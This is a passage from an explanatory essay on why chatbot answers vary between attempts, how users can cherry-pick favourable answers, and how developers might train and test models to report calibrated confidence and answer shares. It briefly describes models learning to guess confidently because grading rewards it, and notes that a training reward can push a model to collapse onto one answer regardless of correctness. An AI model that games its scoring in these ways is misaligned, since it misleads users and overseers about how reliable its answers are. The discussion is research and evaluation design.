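A developer could try to remove the variation instead of reporting it. If the model always gave the same answer, the tenant couldn't get a different one by pressing a button, and two people with the same problem would get the same advice. Those are benefits, but a steady answer looks equally firm whether there were strong grounds for it or almost none.

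Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 55% on one legal question and 99% on another, and that these figures match how often yes is correct. With ordinary sampling, answers to the first question split almost evenly, and a user who asks several times will probably notice. If the developer instead sets the software to always choose the likelier answer, both questions get a yes every time.

Over 100 questions like the closer one, the model would give users a firm yes every time and be wrong about 45 times. With random sampling, it would have been right about 50 times instead of 55. The change therefore makes the model a little more accurate, but asking again no longer gives users any hint that the question was close.

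A chatbot can answer consistently and still express uncertainty. It could reply every time that the law probably requires 30 days' notice but that the case is close. The tenant couldn't get a firmer answer by asking again, and the landlord would see the doubt in any screenshot of the full answer.

Developers also need to choose their measure of consistency carefully. When OpenAI launched its o3-pro model in June 2025, it reported "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four attempts. This is better than measuring agreement alone because it gives no credit for repeating a wrong answer.

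A model whose mistakes are harder to find can still score higher on this measure. If one model is right in 80% of draws on every question, and another is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, a single answer from either is equally reliable. The first would pass on 41% of questions and the second on 80%, although asking again could expose only the first model's errors.

### Leaving it to the user

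Another view is that the user is responsible for selective citation. The model should answer as well as it can, and people should be honest about what it told them. The tenant who leaves out the "no" answers misleads the landlord. If someone asks ten friends and quotes the only one who agreed, nobody blames that friend for failing to mention the other nine.

Most of the blame does lie there, but the landlord can call the friend and ask what they said, whereas asking the chatbot again only produces a new answer. Many people may also select answers without meaning to, since someone who asks again because an answer looked wrong may never think of that as choosing evidence.

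The company is also better placed than the tenant or the landlord to measure how often the chatbot gives each answer. Publishing those figures would leave users responsible, since they would still decide what to pass on. It would also fit OpenAI's current aim of facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

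Still, answering well is sometimes enough, as when the model quotes a section of the law that the landlord can look up.

### What an honest report would say

For a factual question with a checkable answer, the model should check first if it can. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the 2025 Spec recommends searching the web and giving a figure with its date and source. A variation report is useful when the model can't find a source, and it should direct the reader to one:

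> Six of ten fresh answers to this question gave 30 days and four gave 60. It's best to check the tenancy law where you live before relying on either figure.

If all ten answers gave 30 days, the report could say so, but it shouldn't imply that this confirms the figure.

Forecasts need a different report, because the answer shares and the probability of the event can be far apart. Suppose a user asks whether rents in a city will rise by more than 5% next year, and the model's estimate is 60%. It might answer "probably yes" in all ten draws. The answers don't vary, but the outcome is still quite uncertain. The report should start with the probability and keep the spread separate:

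> The chance of a rise above 5% is about 60%. Ten fresh estimates ranged from 50% to 70%. That range shows how much the estimate changes between tries, not how wrong it could be.

OpenAI's 2025 rule discouraged giving percentages by default, but a user who asks how likely something is has asked for a number. The same applies to other uncertain judgments, such as whether a job candidate will stay for two years. Ten answers that agree closely may only show that the model processes the same incomplete evidence the same way each time.

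Moral and political questions may have several defensible answers. Three noes and a yes about the sister don't mean that there is a 75% chance she did nothing wrong. They aren't a poll of public opinion either. The 2025 Spec told models to present opinions as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty about them, and Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment and nuance where people face moral uncertainty and disagreement. A report in that spirit would explain what the answers turn on:

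> Most answers to this question side with your sister, because the trip was for work. Some side with you, because an engagement party happens only once. People who agree on the facts could still disagree about which matters more.

The woman could crop this to the sentence that suits her, but that sentence would still start with "Some". The wording leaves out the count because her relatives might treat three to one as a jury's vote. Without the count, though, a split of 55 to 45 would read much the same as one of 95 to 5. The service could keep the exact figures for anyone who asks.

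A chatbot shouldn't report how much its answers vary on some moral questions. If a man asks whether he may trick his grandmother out of her savings, and one answer in fifty contains an excuse for it, that answer is a mistake. Presenting it as a minority view would make it look respectable, and saying only that "opinions differ" would be epistemic cowardice. Counting answers can't separate a defensible minority view from an error, so someone has to judge. On a contested political question, the developer would then decide which views count as reasonable.

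## Training a model to report its uncertainty and its variation

A service can measure how much its answers vary by generating ten for every question, but the extra answers cost money. A model might give similar information in a single answer if developers train it to report either the probability that its answer is correct or how often it would give each answer if asked the same question repeatedly.

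Suppose the law requires 60 days' notice of a rent increase, but a chatbot answers 30 days nine times out of ten. An accurate report of its variation would be that 90% of fresh answers give 30 days. A landlord who took this as a 90% chance that the law requires 30 days would be badly misled. The chatbot can't tell that this particular answer is wrong, but it could learn that the local legal details it gives nine times out of ten are right only 60% of the time. It should then state 60% confidence.

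Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two models on 100 trivia questions. For each answer, they recorded the model's stated confidence and checked whether three further answers agreed. One model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three further answers. The other made eight and repeated two in all three. Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 95% of pairs, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement. The test was small, and three extra answers give only a crude measure of agreement.

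The question about the sister has no answer key, so developers can't train a model to report its chance of answering it correctly. They can still train the model to report how often it would give each answer. The training studies generally don't involve users. They show what a chatbot could report with each answer, before anyone chooses which answer to keep.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

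In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked once would have seen a date with no sign of doubt.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined used this grading.

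The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. A tester can check whether it does by varying the threshold, without asking for a percentage. This avoids what the paper calls unnatural remarks, such as being 1/365 certain of a birthday.

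A model that declined to guess would also give users fewer answers to choose from. Someone hoping to hear that Kalai was born in March could ask many times without getting a date. The argument is about incentives, though, and the paper doesn't measure how much models would improve if the tests changed. A penalty also wouldn't prevent errors that the model has good reason to be sure of.

### The Brier score

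A model can also answer every question and state its confidence in each answer. The Brier score for an answer is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the result *a*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Suppose the answer's true probability of being right is *p*. The average score is then

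p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so the model gets its best (lowest) average score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is 60%, saying 60% gives an average score of 0.24, and saying 100% gives 0.40. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

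The same algebra works for answer shares. If *a* is 1 when the next fresh draw gives the same answer and 0 when it doesn't, the best value of *q* is that answer's share. Developers can therefore use the Brier score for either number, depending on what they count as a success.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many responses, a program gives each one a reward, and the training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from it:

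R = a − (q − a)²

| | Says 90% | Says 50% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

If the model states its true probability *p*, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with *p*, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence.

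Some other proper scoring rules bring that problem back. The logarithmic score penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two passages. They removed one passage from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. In a separate run, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

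| Test | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, new reward | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with missing passages | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets, same training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

In the first two rows, the calibration error under the usual reward nearly equals the share of wrong answers, which is what happens when a model claims near certainty every time. The new reward removed most of this error on familiar questions and roughly halved it on unfamiliar ones, with little effect on accuracy. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty did much less, reducing the error in the first row only from 0.37 to 0.34.

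The new reward did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the questions with missing passages, a model that was right 62% of the time and always said 62% would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model scored only slightly better, at 0.21. A tenant who reads "62% sure" may therefore learn how reliable the chatbot is in general but little about whether this particular answer is right.

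Redrawing can also reveal contradictions. When only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers should total no more than 100%. The totals stayed close to 100% on the kind of question used in training, but exceeded it on others. The tenant might get a yes with 70% confidence on one draw and a no with 60% on another, and send the landlord only the yes. When Damani and colleagues had the model reconsider its confidence in the same answer several times, the figure usually changed little. Where it does change, a user could redraw until both the answer and the confidence suit them.

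### Later versions of the reward

Some of the same researchers later trained models to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) observe that training often concentrates a model's draws on one dominant answer, even where others are plausible. They penalise the average squared error across all the answers the model lists. In one example, a patient has a fever and is coughing blood, and the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

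On a set of medical cases, this model scored higher for finding correct diagnoses than a single-answer model sampled three times (0.77 compared with 0.65), and it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. However, its first diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%). On programming tasks, the first answer improved.

A list like this is harder to crop than a separate note, but its percentages give the chance that each answer is right, not how often the model gives that answer. The model might produce the same list every time it is asked.

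Other work from 2026 deals with difficulties in the training itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that the best possible response is both accurate and calibrated, but a model has to reach it in small steps. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that the steps that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, and it trains the two separately. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) uses both the confidence a model expresses while reasoning and the figure it gives at the end.

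The confidence levels a model tends to state before this training also affect the result. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the training usually compares the rewards of several responses to the same question, so it can learn only from the confidence levels in those responses. If a model says 95% every time, the training has no 60% response to reinforce, even if 60% would earn a better reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that the reward encourages calibration but doesn't guarantee it, so developers still have to check the model's calibration on questions they left out of training.

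### Teaching a model its own answer shares

To train a variation report, a developer would take four steps:

1. Draw *k* answers to each training question, each in a new conversation.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Divide the size of each group by *k* to get its share.
4. Train the model to state those shares when it gets the question once.

Suppose seven of ten draws answer yes to the tenant's question. The estimated share is 0.7, with a standard error of

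√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14

With ten draws, the true share could plausibly lie between about 40% and 90%. A hundred draws would reduce the standard error to about 0.05. The developer can tolerate noisy figures for single questions because random errors tend to average out over thousands of questions. A user reading the figure for one question doesn't get that averaging, so "about 70%" would be too precise if it rested on only ten draws.

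*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) is the closest test of this approach. Cacioli drew ten answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The number of right answers set the confidence the model should state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This mixes the two targets, because it measures the share of answers that were right, so it needs an answer key.

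Cacioli had registered the plan in advance. The first version failed because it kept only the questions on which the most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining examples called for high confidence, so the model learned to be confident about everything.

A second version, which Cacioli had not registered, used all 2,000 questions. Before training, the model's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 55% of pairs, little better than chance. This rose to 77% after training, but was 50% when Cacioli shuffled the confidence levels among the questions as a check.

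However, the trained model used only two levels, 95% and 5%. It was right 77% of the time when it said 95% and 22% of the time when it said 5%. One reason may be that all ten draws were right on 48% of the training questions and all ten were wrong on 36%, which left few examples in between. Asking again is most likely to change the answer on those in-between questions. Accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%, so the training changed the model's answers as well as its reports about them.

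### Grouping answers by meaning

Before computing the share of draws that give an answer, researchers must decide which answers count as the same. According to *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), they commonly have a second model judge whether two short answers mean the same thing. For long answers, they break the text into separate claims and check whether the other draws support each one.

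Semantic entropy, which became well known through a paper in *Nature* in 2024, turns the groups into one number. If the groups have shares s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ s<sub>i</sub> log₂ s<sub>i</sub>

Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, 1 for an even split between yes and no, and 0.88 for a split of seven to three. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found a measure of this kind the most robust of the signals it tested, but noted the drawback of having to draw several answers each time. Entropy is also the same for seven yeses and three noes as for three yeses and seven noes, so it leaves out what the landlord most needs to know, which is the answer the model gives more often.

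Grouping errors can change the result a lot. Suppose three of the tenant's seven yeses add "but only for monthly tenancies". If the grouping model counts them as plain yeses, the report shows 70% yes. If it groups them separately, the report shows 40% yes, 30% conditional yes and 30% no. With ten draws, each misplaced answer moves a share by ten percentage points. A model that always overlooks conditions will make the same mistake in every training example, and more draws won't correct it.

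Researchers also disagree about how to score a claim that other sampled answers omit. Suppose one answer adds that the notice must be in writing, and 20 further answers don't mention it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* counts only contradictions, so the claim would get full confidence. *MetaFaith*, a study of how models word their doubts, gives half credit for each answer judged not to apply, so the same claim could get 50%.

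### Matching words of doubt to the answers

Most chatbots express doubt in words, not percentages. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested whether those words match how consistent a model's answers are. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls such a match faithful calibration, to distinguish it from a match with the facts.

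Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. A judging model rated how decisively each claim was worded, from 0 to 1, and checked how far 20 further answers supported it. The claim's score was 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and support. A claim that 70% of the answers support scores 0.7 if the chatbot states it flatly, and 1 if the chatbot says "probably" and the judge rates that wording 0.7. The overall score gives each level of support equal weight.

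A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple requests to express doubt, they averaged 0.50 to 0.62. Liu and colleagues then wrote longer instructions for models to reflect on their own confidence, and these raised scores by up to 61%.

The measure can reward uniform hedging. A chatbot that worded every claim with the same medium doubt would score 0.75, higher than all of those averages, yet the tenant couldn't use its wording to distinguish answers it always gives from answers it gives half the time.

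Scores somewhat above 0.75 are therefore more convincing if they hold at every level of support. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.82 for a small Llama model and 0.83 for a small Qwen model. After training, the Llama model's wording matched its consistency about equally well whether its answers varied a lot or a little. Before training, the match was poor for the answers that varied most.

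Training a model to report how likely it is to be correct can make it worse at reporting how much its answers vary. Liu and colleagues tried two methods designed to match confidence to correctness, and both made the wording much less faithful to that variation. Faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A third method had mixed effects. Developers who want a chatbot to report both numbers will probably need to train and check each one separately.

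### Summarising all the possible answers

A full report of a model's variation would name its rival answers as well as its confidence in one of them. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models to see whether they could do this.

The researchers used a fill-in-the-blank test to check whether a summary was faithful to the model's sampled answers. Suppose a model summarises its answers by saying that Australia's first prime minister was probably Edmund Barton, but could have been one of two other men. The researchers take a fresh answer from the same model and hide a word, such as the surname. A judging model guesses the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 of the model's answers. If the summary is faithful, the two sets of guesses should be alike. The score measures how far apart they are, so lower is better.

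| What Qwen2.5 72B produced | Score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 91 |
| A summary of the possible answers | 94 |
| A summary after reasoning about the possible answers | 96 |
| A summary after reading 20 of its own draws | 84 |

When the model tried to summarise its possible answers without seeing any, it did slightly worse than if it had just answered the question. On 36% of questions, its reasoned summary offered several possibilities although its sampled answers were all the same. The tenant would then read that opinions differ on a point that the chatbot answers the same way every time. Models trained specifically to reason did no better, and neither did two methods of further training on summaries.

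An ordinary answer is hard to improve on partly because models are often consistent. The largest Gemma model tested gave the same answer every time on 71% of questions, and for those questions an ordinary answer is the best possible summary of the model's responses. The smallest Qwen model was this consistent on only 7% of questions.

Cacioli's partial success is consistent with these failures, because that model only had to give a numerical confidence for one answer, whereas a summary must also list the other answers and their likelihoods. All these models are old or small by current standards, and newer ones may assess their own answers better.

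### Answering in requested proportions

In a related experiment, *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) asked models to vary their answers on purpose. It told them to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and sent each request 100 times. Asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it twice in 100 tries. At 49%, models still answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". All eight models tested behaved this way, and raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum made almost no difference.

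The models could work out the right proportions. In one task, they had to assign a piece of genetic data to one of two genes, and the best strategy was to choose gene A 40% of the time. They worked out the 40% figure but almost never chose A.

This suggests that a developer can't simply tell a model that is 70% sure of yes to say yes in 70% of conversations. It leaves open whether models can report how often they give each answer, which is a different task from producing answers at a set rate. In the gene task the models described the rate correctly, but they had calculated it from numbers in the question, so the result doesn't show that they can report how often they actually give an answer.

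The experiment also gives a reason to sample a model's answers separately rather than ask it to list them. When Yang and Zhang asked for several choices in one response, the first was nearly always the more likely option, and later ones compensated for it. With ten choices, the overall proportions came closer to those requested but were too regular. At a requested rate of 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" in ten far more often than chance would produce. If the tenant asks a chatbot to list ten answers it might have given, the list will reflect the model's estimate of what a mixture should look like. Ten separate conversations could give quite a different split.

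### Collapse and stale reports

A model could also learn to make its own answers easier to predict. Suppose training rewards it for predicting its next answer, and it says yes 70% of the time. Even if it correctly reports 70%, its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If it always said yes and reported 100%, its score would be 0, the best possible. The training therefore rewards it for always giving the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

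A developer can avoid this by taking the shares from a frozen copy of the model and training only the report. Even then, the training may change the answers, as it did in Cacioli's experiment, so the developer has to sample new answers from the trained model and check that its reports still match them.

Reports can also go out of date without any further training, because answer shares depend on the temperature. For example, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) created its training data at a temperature of 1.5 and tested the model at 0.6. A gap like that would matter a great deal for a variation report. If one token decides between yes and no, and yes has a 70% share at a temperature of 1, its share is 64% at 1.5 and 80% at 0.6. A model that had learned to report 64% would understate its consistency at 0.6.

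A share of answers measured in new conversations no longer applies once the tenant has told the chatbot that the landlord is a bully. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or web search can also change the shares for every user at once. A report should therefore include its scope, such as fresh answers to this question without the earlier conversation.

The confidence a model reports also depends on how someone asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for the model's confidence without changing its meaning. The reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A tenant who wants to send the landlord an answer marked "over 80% sure" may only need to rephrase the request.

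### Letting the model see earlier draws

When the woman opens a fourth conversation about her sister, the model normally can't see that it already answered no three times. If the product supplies those answers, the model can count them instead of estimating how often it gives each one. The Qwen model in the table gave its best summary after reading 20 of its own sampled answers. Across the models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested, this took about 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary answer.

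However, an answer the model writes after reading earlier ones is not independent of them. The model might repeat the three noes for consistency, or compensate for them with a yes, as Yang and Zhang's models did within a single response. If the woman then got a yes, neither she nor her relatives could tell whether the model had found a better argument or was only adding variety.

To avoid this, the service could generate each draw from the question alone and give the draws to the model only when it writes the report.

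## How to test whether a reported uncertainty prevents selective citation

Developers usually check a chatbot's stated confidence with a calibration score, which is computed over all its answers. A chatbot with a perfect score can still mislead a landlord who sees only the answer a tenant chose to send.

### A perfect score on average

The usual score is the *expected calibration error*. A tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. If bin *b* holds n<sub>b</sub> of the N answers, the error is

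ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so zero is best. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on half its answers and 60% on the rest, and it gets 80% of the first group and 60% of the second right, its error is 0.05.

The chatbot with a fixed lean gives the right answer in 90% of draws on seven out of eight questions and in 10% of draws on the eighth. One version reports 80% confidence in every answer. Another reports 87.5% when it gives its usual answer to a question and 12.5% when it gives its rare one. Suppose many tenants want a yes and each asks up to ten times, and half of their claims are true.

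| Confidence the chatbot states | Error over all answers | Error over the selected yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.22 |
| 87.5% for the usual answer, 12.5% for the rare one | 0 | 0 |

Only 58% of the selected yeses are right, so the flat 80% is far too high for them. In the other version, about four in ten of the selected yeses carry the 12.5% warning, and both figures stay accurate.

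The same problem occurs in online advertising. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Microsoft system in which a model estimates whether an ad is relevant to a search and later filters remove many of the ads. The calibration error rose from under 2 percentage points to about 8 after filtering, although the model hadn't changed. The paper proves that a calibrated score stays calibrated if the selection uses no information about the outcome beyond what the score already reflects. The flat 80% fails this condition because it ignores which answer the chatbot usually gives.

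Their remedy was to recalibrate the score on the ads that survived the filters, which cut the error before the ad auction by 60% to 71%. That would work less well for a chatbot, because lowering every confidence figure to 58% would suit tenants who keep asking but understate the evidence from those who ask once. The developer can't tell the two groups apart, so the confidence has to be accurate whichever answer the user picks.

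*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines a calibration error that counts only selected cases. In that paper, the developer selects the cases on which the model is better calibrated, whereas a tenant who wants a chatbot to say yes isn't trying to select for calibration.

### A proposed test in three parts

The following is a proposed design, not an established benchmark. It has three parts:

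1. A *search test* measures how easily a user can get the answer they want.
2. A *crop test* checks whether that answer, read alone, still shows how typical it was.
3. A *reader test* measures whether this information leads third-party readers to sound beliefs.

**The search test.** A program plays a user who wants a particular answer and asks up to *k* times. The tester doesn't need to run every search. It is enough to draw *n* answers in separate conversations, count the *c* answers that match the target, and calculate

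1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* draws that contain no target. If four of 20 draws are yes and the user will try five times, the fraction is 4,368/15,504, and the user gets at least one yes about 72% of the time.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced this estimator to measure how often at least one of several programs passes its tests. Putting the observed rate, 4/20, into the basic formula for at least one success gives 67% instead, but that method's estimates are too low on average. Suppose the target answer has a true share of 50%, so two tries find it 75% of the time, and a tester estimates that figure from only two draws. The draws contain zero, one or two target answers with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The basic formula then gives 0%,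 75% or 100%, which averages 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages the correct 75%.

The estimator assumes independent draws from one prompt, and *n* should be reasonably large compared with *k*, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains. To cover a user who rewords the question, the tester can draw answers to each wording separately and multiply the chances that each try fails to get the wanted answer. Suppose five wordings produce a yes in 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% of draws. Trying each once gets at least one yes 74% of the time, compared with 67% for five tries at a single wording that produces a yes in 20% of draws, the average of the five. A user who finds the last wording and asks it five times gets a yes 99% of the time. This calculation doesn't work for a user who argues with the chatbot, so the program has to hold each conversation in full.

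A yes may come with a clear warning, so getting one doesn't by itself mean the uncertainty report has failed. The tester should also count how often the user gets a confident yes. If only one of the four yeses states a confidence of 80% or more, a user who asks five times will get a confident yes 25% of the time.

In the crop test, the tester takes an answer that the search found and cuts it as a person might, to its first sentence or the few lines that fit on a phone screen. Someone who has seen nothing else estimates how many fresh answers out of ten would agree with it. The tester compares this estimate with the true share, then does the same for the uncropped answer. If the estimates get much worse after cropping, the warning is in the wrong place. If the product reports a chance of being right instead of a share, the tester compares that figure with how often the selected answers are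 right.

A tester shouldn't use the same draws to choose an answer and to estimate how often the model gives it. Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers. If the tester draws ten responses and picks the more common answer, that answer will make up 62% of the ten on average, although its true share is 50%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this bias by choosing the answer with one set of draws and estimating its share with another.

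The tester should try several subjects, because hedging words don't have a fixed meaning. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* measured how consistently 13 models repeated the claims they introduced with phrases such as "I think". On a scale from 0 to 1, a phrase's typical consistency on one set of questions predicted its consistency on similar questions with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, which rose to 0.12 to 0.29 on different sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to rank its phrases in a similar order across sets, with a correlation of 0.86, but this fell to 0.39 when the researchers left out unhedged claims. A landlord who has learned what "probably" means in a chatbot's legal answers could misread it in a medical one. Reporting a count, such as "two of ten", avoids this problem.

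In a reader test, participants first say how likely they think a claim is. The tester then randomly assigns them to see a selected answer with or without the reported uncertainty, and asks again. The tester compares each new belief with the one that the chatbot's full set of answers would justify.

Suppose two of ten fresh answers to the tenant's question were yes, which for the chatbot with a fixed lean justifies 12.5% confidence in yes. If readers who saw only the yes moved from 50% to 75%, and readers who also saw the count moved to 30%, the count would have cut the error from 62.5 points to 17.5. A tester wouldn't know a real model's lean in advance, and would have to check on a large separate set of questions with known answers how often an answer with a 20% share is right. The tester should also average the size of each person's error, because otherwise one reader who is too trusting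 and another who is too sceptical would cancel out.

Participants should also say whether they expect the chatbot to repeat its answer. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Copilot users commonly believed that the same question would get the same response later if the sources hadn't changed. People who believe this have little reason to wonder how many times someone asked before citing an answer.

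Testing whether the reported uncertainty discourages people from selecting answers requires real participants rather than simulated ones. A tester could pay participants to persuade a reader, let them ask again and crop the answers as they like, and record every answer they get. If participants who see the counts ask fewer times than those who don't, or send the count along with the answer, the report is preventing some selection as well as warning readers about it.

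### Controls

When a question has a known answer, the tester can work out which belief is justified. That isn't possible for the question about the sister, so readers should instead estimate how often the chatbot would take the woman's side. A way of reporting uncertainty that works for tenancy law questions might fail for this one, for example if relatives treat the count of answers as a vote.

Some readers should see an answer the tester picked at random, as if the sender had asked once and passed on the answer. A good report keeps readers' beliefs accurate for these honest answers too. If readers become equally suspicious whether the count is two in ten or ten in ten, the report has only made them distrust chatbots. Another group could see a count from a different question. If their beliefs improve as much as other readers' do, the report is working as a general caution and its number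 adds nothing.

A chatbot that answered every question with "it depends" would do very well on the search test, because nobody could get a yes from it. The tester therefore also has to check how many clear, correct answers the product still gives. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* recommends showing the loss of correct answers at every error rate, so that a developer can't report only the most flattering one. Its example is a model that cuts its errors from 25% to 5%. If the model's confidence is higher for the right answer in 85% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it loses about 28% of its right answers. To lose under 5%, it would have to reach at least 95% of pairs.

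### How many draws and readers

Twenty draws are enough for a common answer but not for a rare one. If none of the 20 is a yes, the estimator gives a zero chance of success for any number of tries. Yet an answer that the chatbot gives 14% of the time would be missing from about one in 20 sets of 20 draws, and a user would have a 53% chance of getting it within five tries. A tester who wants to show that an answer is hard to get needs a hundred draws or more.

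Close splits need many runs too. In the 50-run experiment on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues checked how often fewer runs identified the item a service most often put first. Eight runs almost always found it when it led the next item by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs found it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. When the lead is that small, it is better to report both shares than to name a winner.

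Repeating each question more times can't make up for having too few questions, because 20 answers about notice periods are little evidence of how the chatbot handles other subjects. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares models' predictions of success with their results over repeated attempts, calculates its margins of error by resampling whole tasks. Likewise, 200 questions answered 20 times each should count as 200 cases, not 4,000.

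If readers' beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, the reader test would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. It would need about 1,600 people in total, because there are four groups, who see either selected or random answers, with or without the reported uncertainty.

### What the test would cost

The readers would probably cost more than the answers. A test with 200 questions, five wordings of each question and 20 draws of each wording needs 20,000 answers, or 40,000 with a fresh set for the crop test. A short answer from GPT-6.1 Terra costs about a fifth of a cent, so 40,000 would cost about $80. Paying 1,600 readers $3 each would cost $4,800.

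Testing can become expensive if the chatbot has to search through documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models financial questions whose answers lay among many irrelevant files. Claude Fable 5 cost about 63 cents per attempt, so 40,000 answers would cost about $25,000.

A result can also go out of date when a company changes its model. *GardenBench* (2026) deals with this by asking models the same questions at the same time every day, for less than $50 for the whole set. A tester could repeat a small part of the search test in the same way.

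### Deciding which draws match the target

With thousands of draws, another model will usually have to judge whether each one gives the target answer. Its mistakes matter more than usual because the test is a search for exceptions. If a chatbot always says no but the grading model misreads 2% of its answers as yes, a simulated user will appear to get a yes within 20 tries 33% of the time. A person should therefore check the answers it marks as matches.

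Running the grading model again isn't a sufficient check, because a model can misread an answer the same way every time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) repeated 200 automated judgments five times each and found them stable, with an average of 92% of the runs agreeing with the most common verdict. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had two people compare 180 extracted lists with the original answers, who found no errors in the first items and errors affecting the full list in 1.1% of the sample.

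The answer key also needs checking. Sánchez found that two of the study's 41 questions were defective when compared with their source documents, and that several of the study's conclusions depended on how strictly the grader matched answers.

Testers who grade answers by meaning also have to allow for cropping. "Yes, for monthly tenancies, but your lease is annual" means no for this tenant, but a screenshot of the first few words shows a yes. The tester should grade both the full answer and the most favourable crop. A chatbot that puts its conditions after the verdict will score worse on the crop.

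### What existing benchmarks cover

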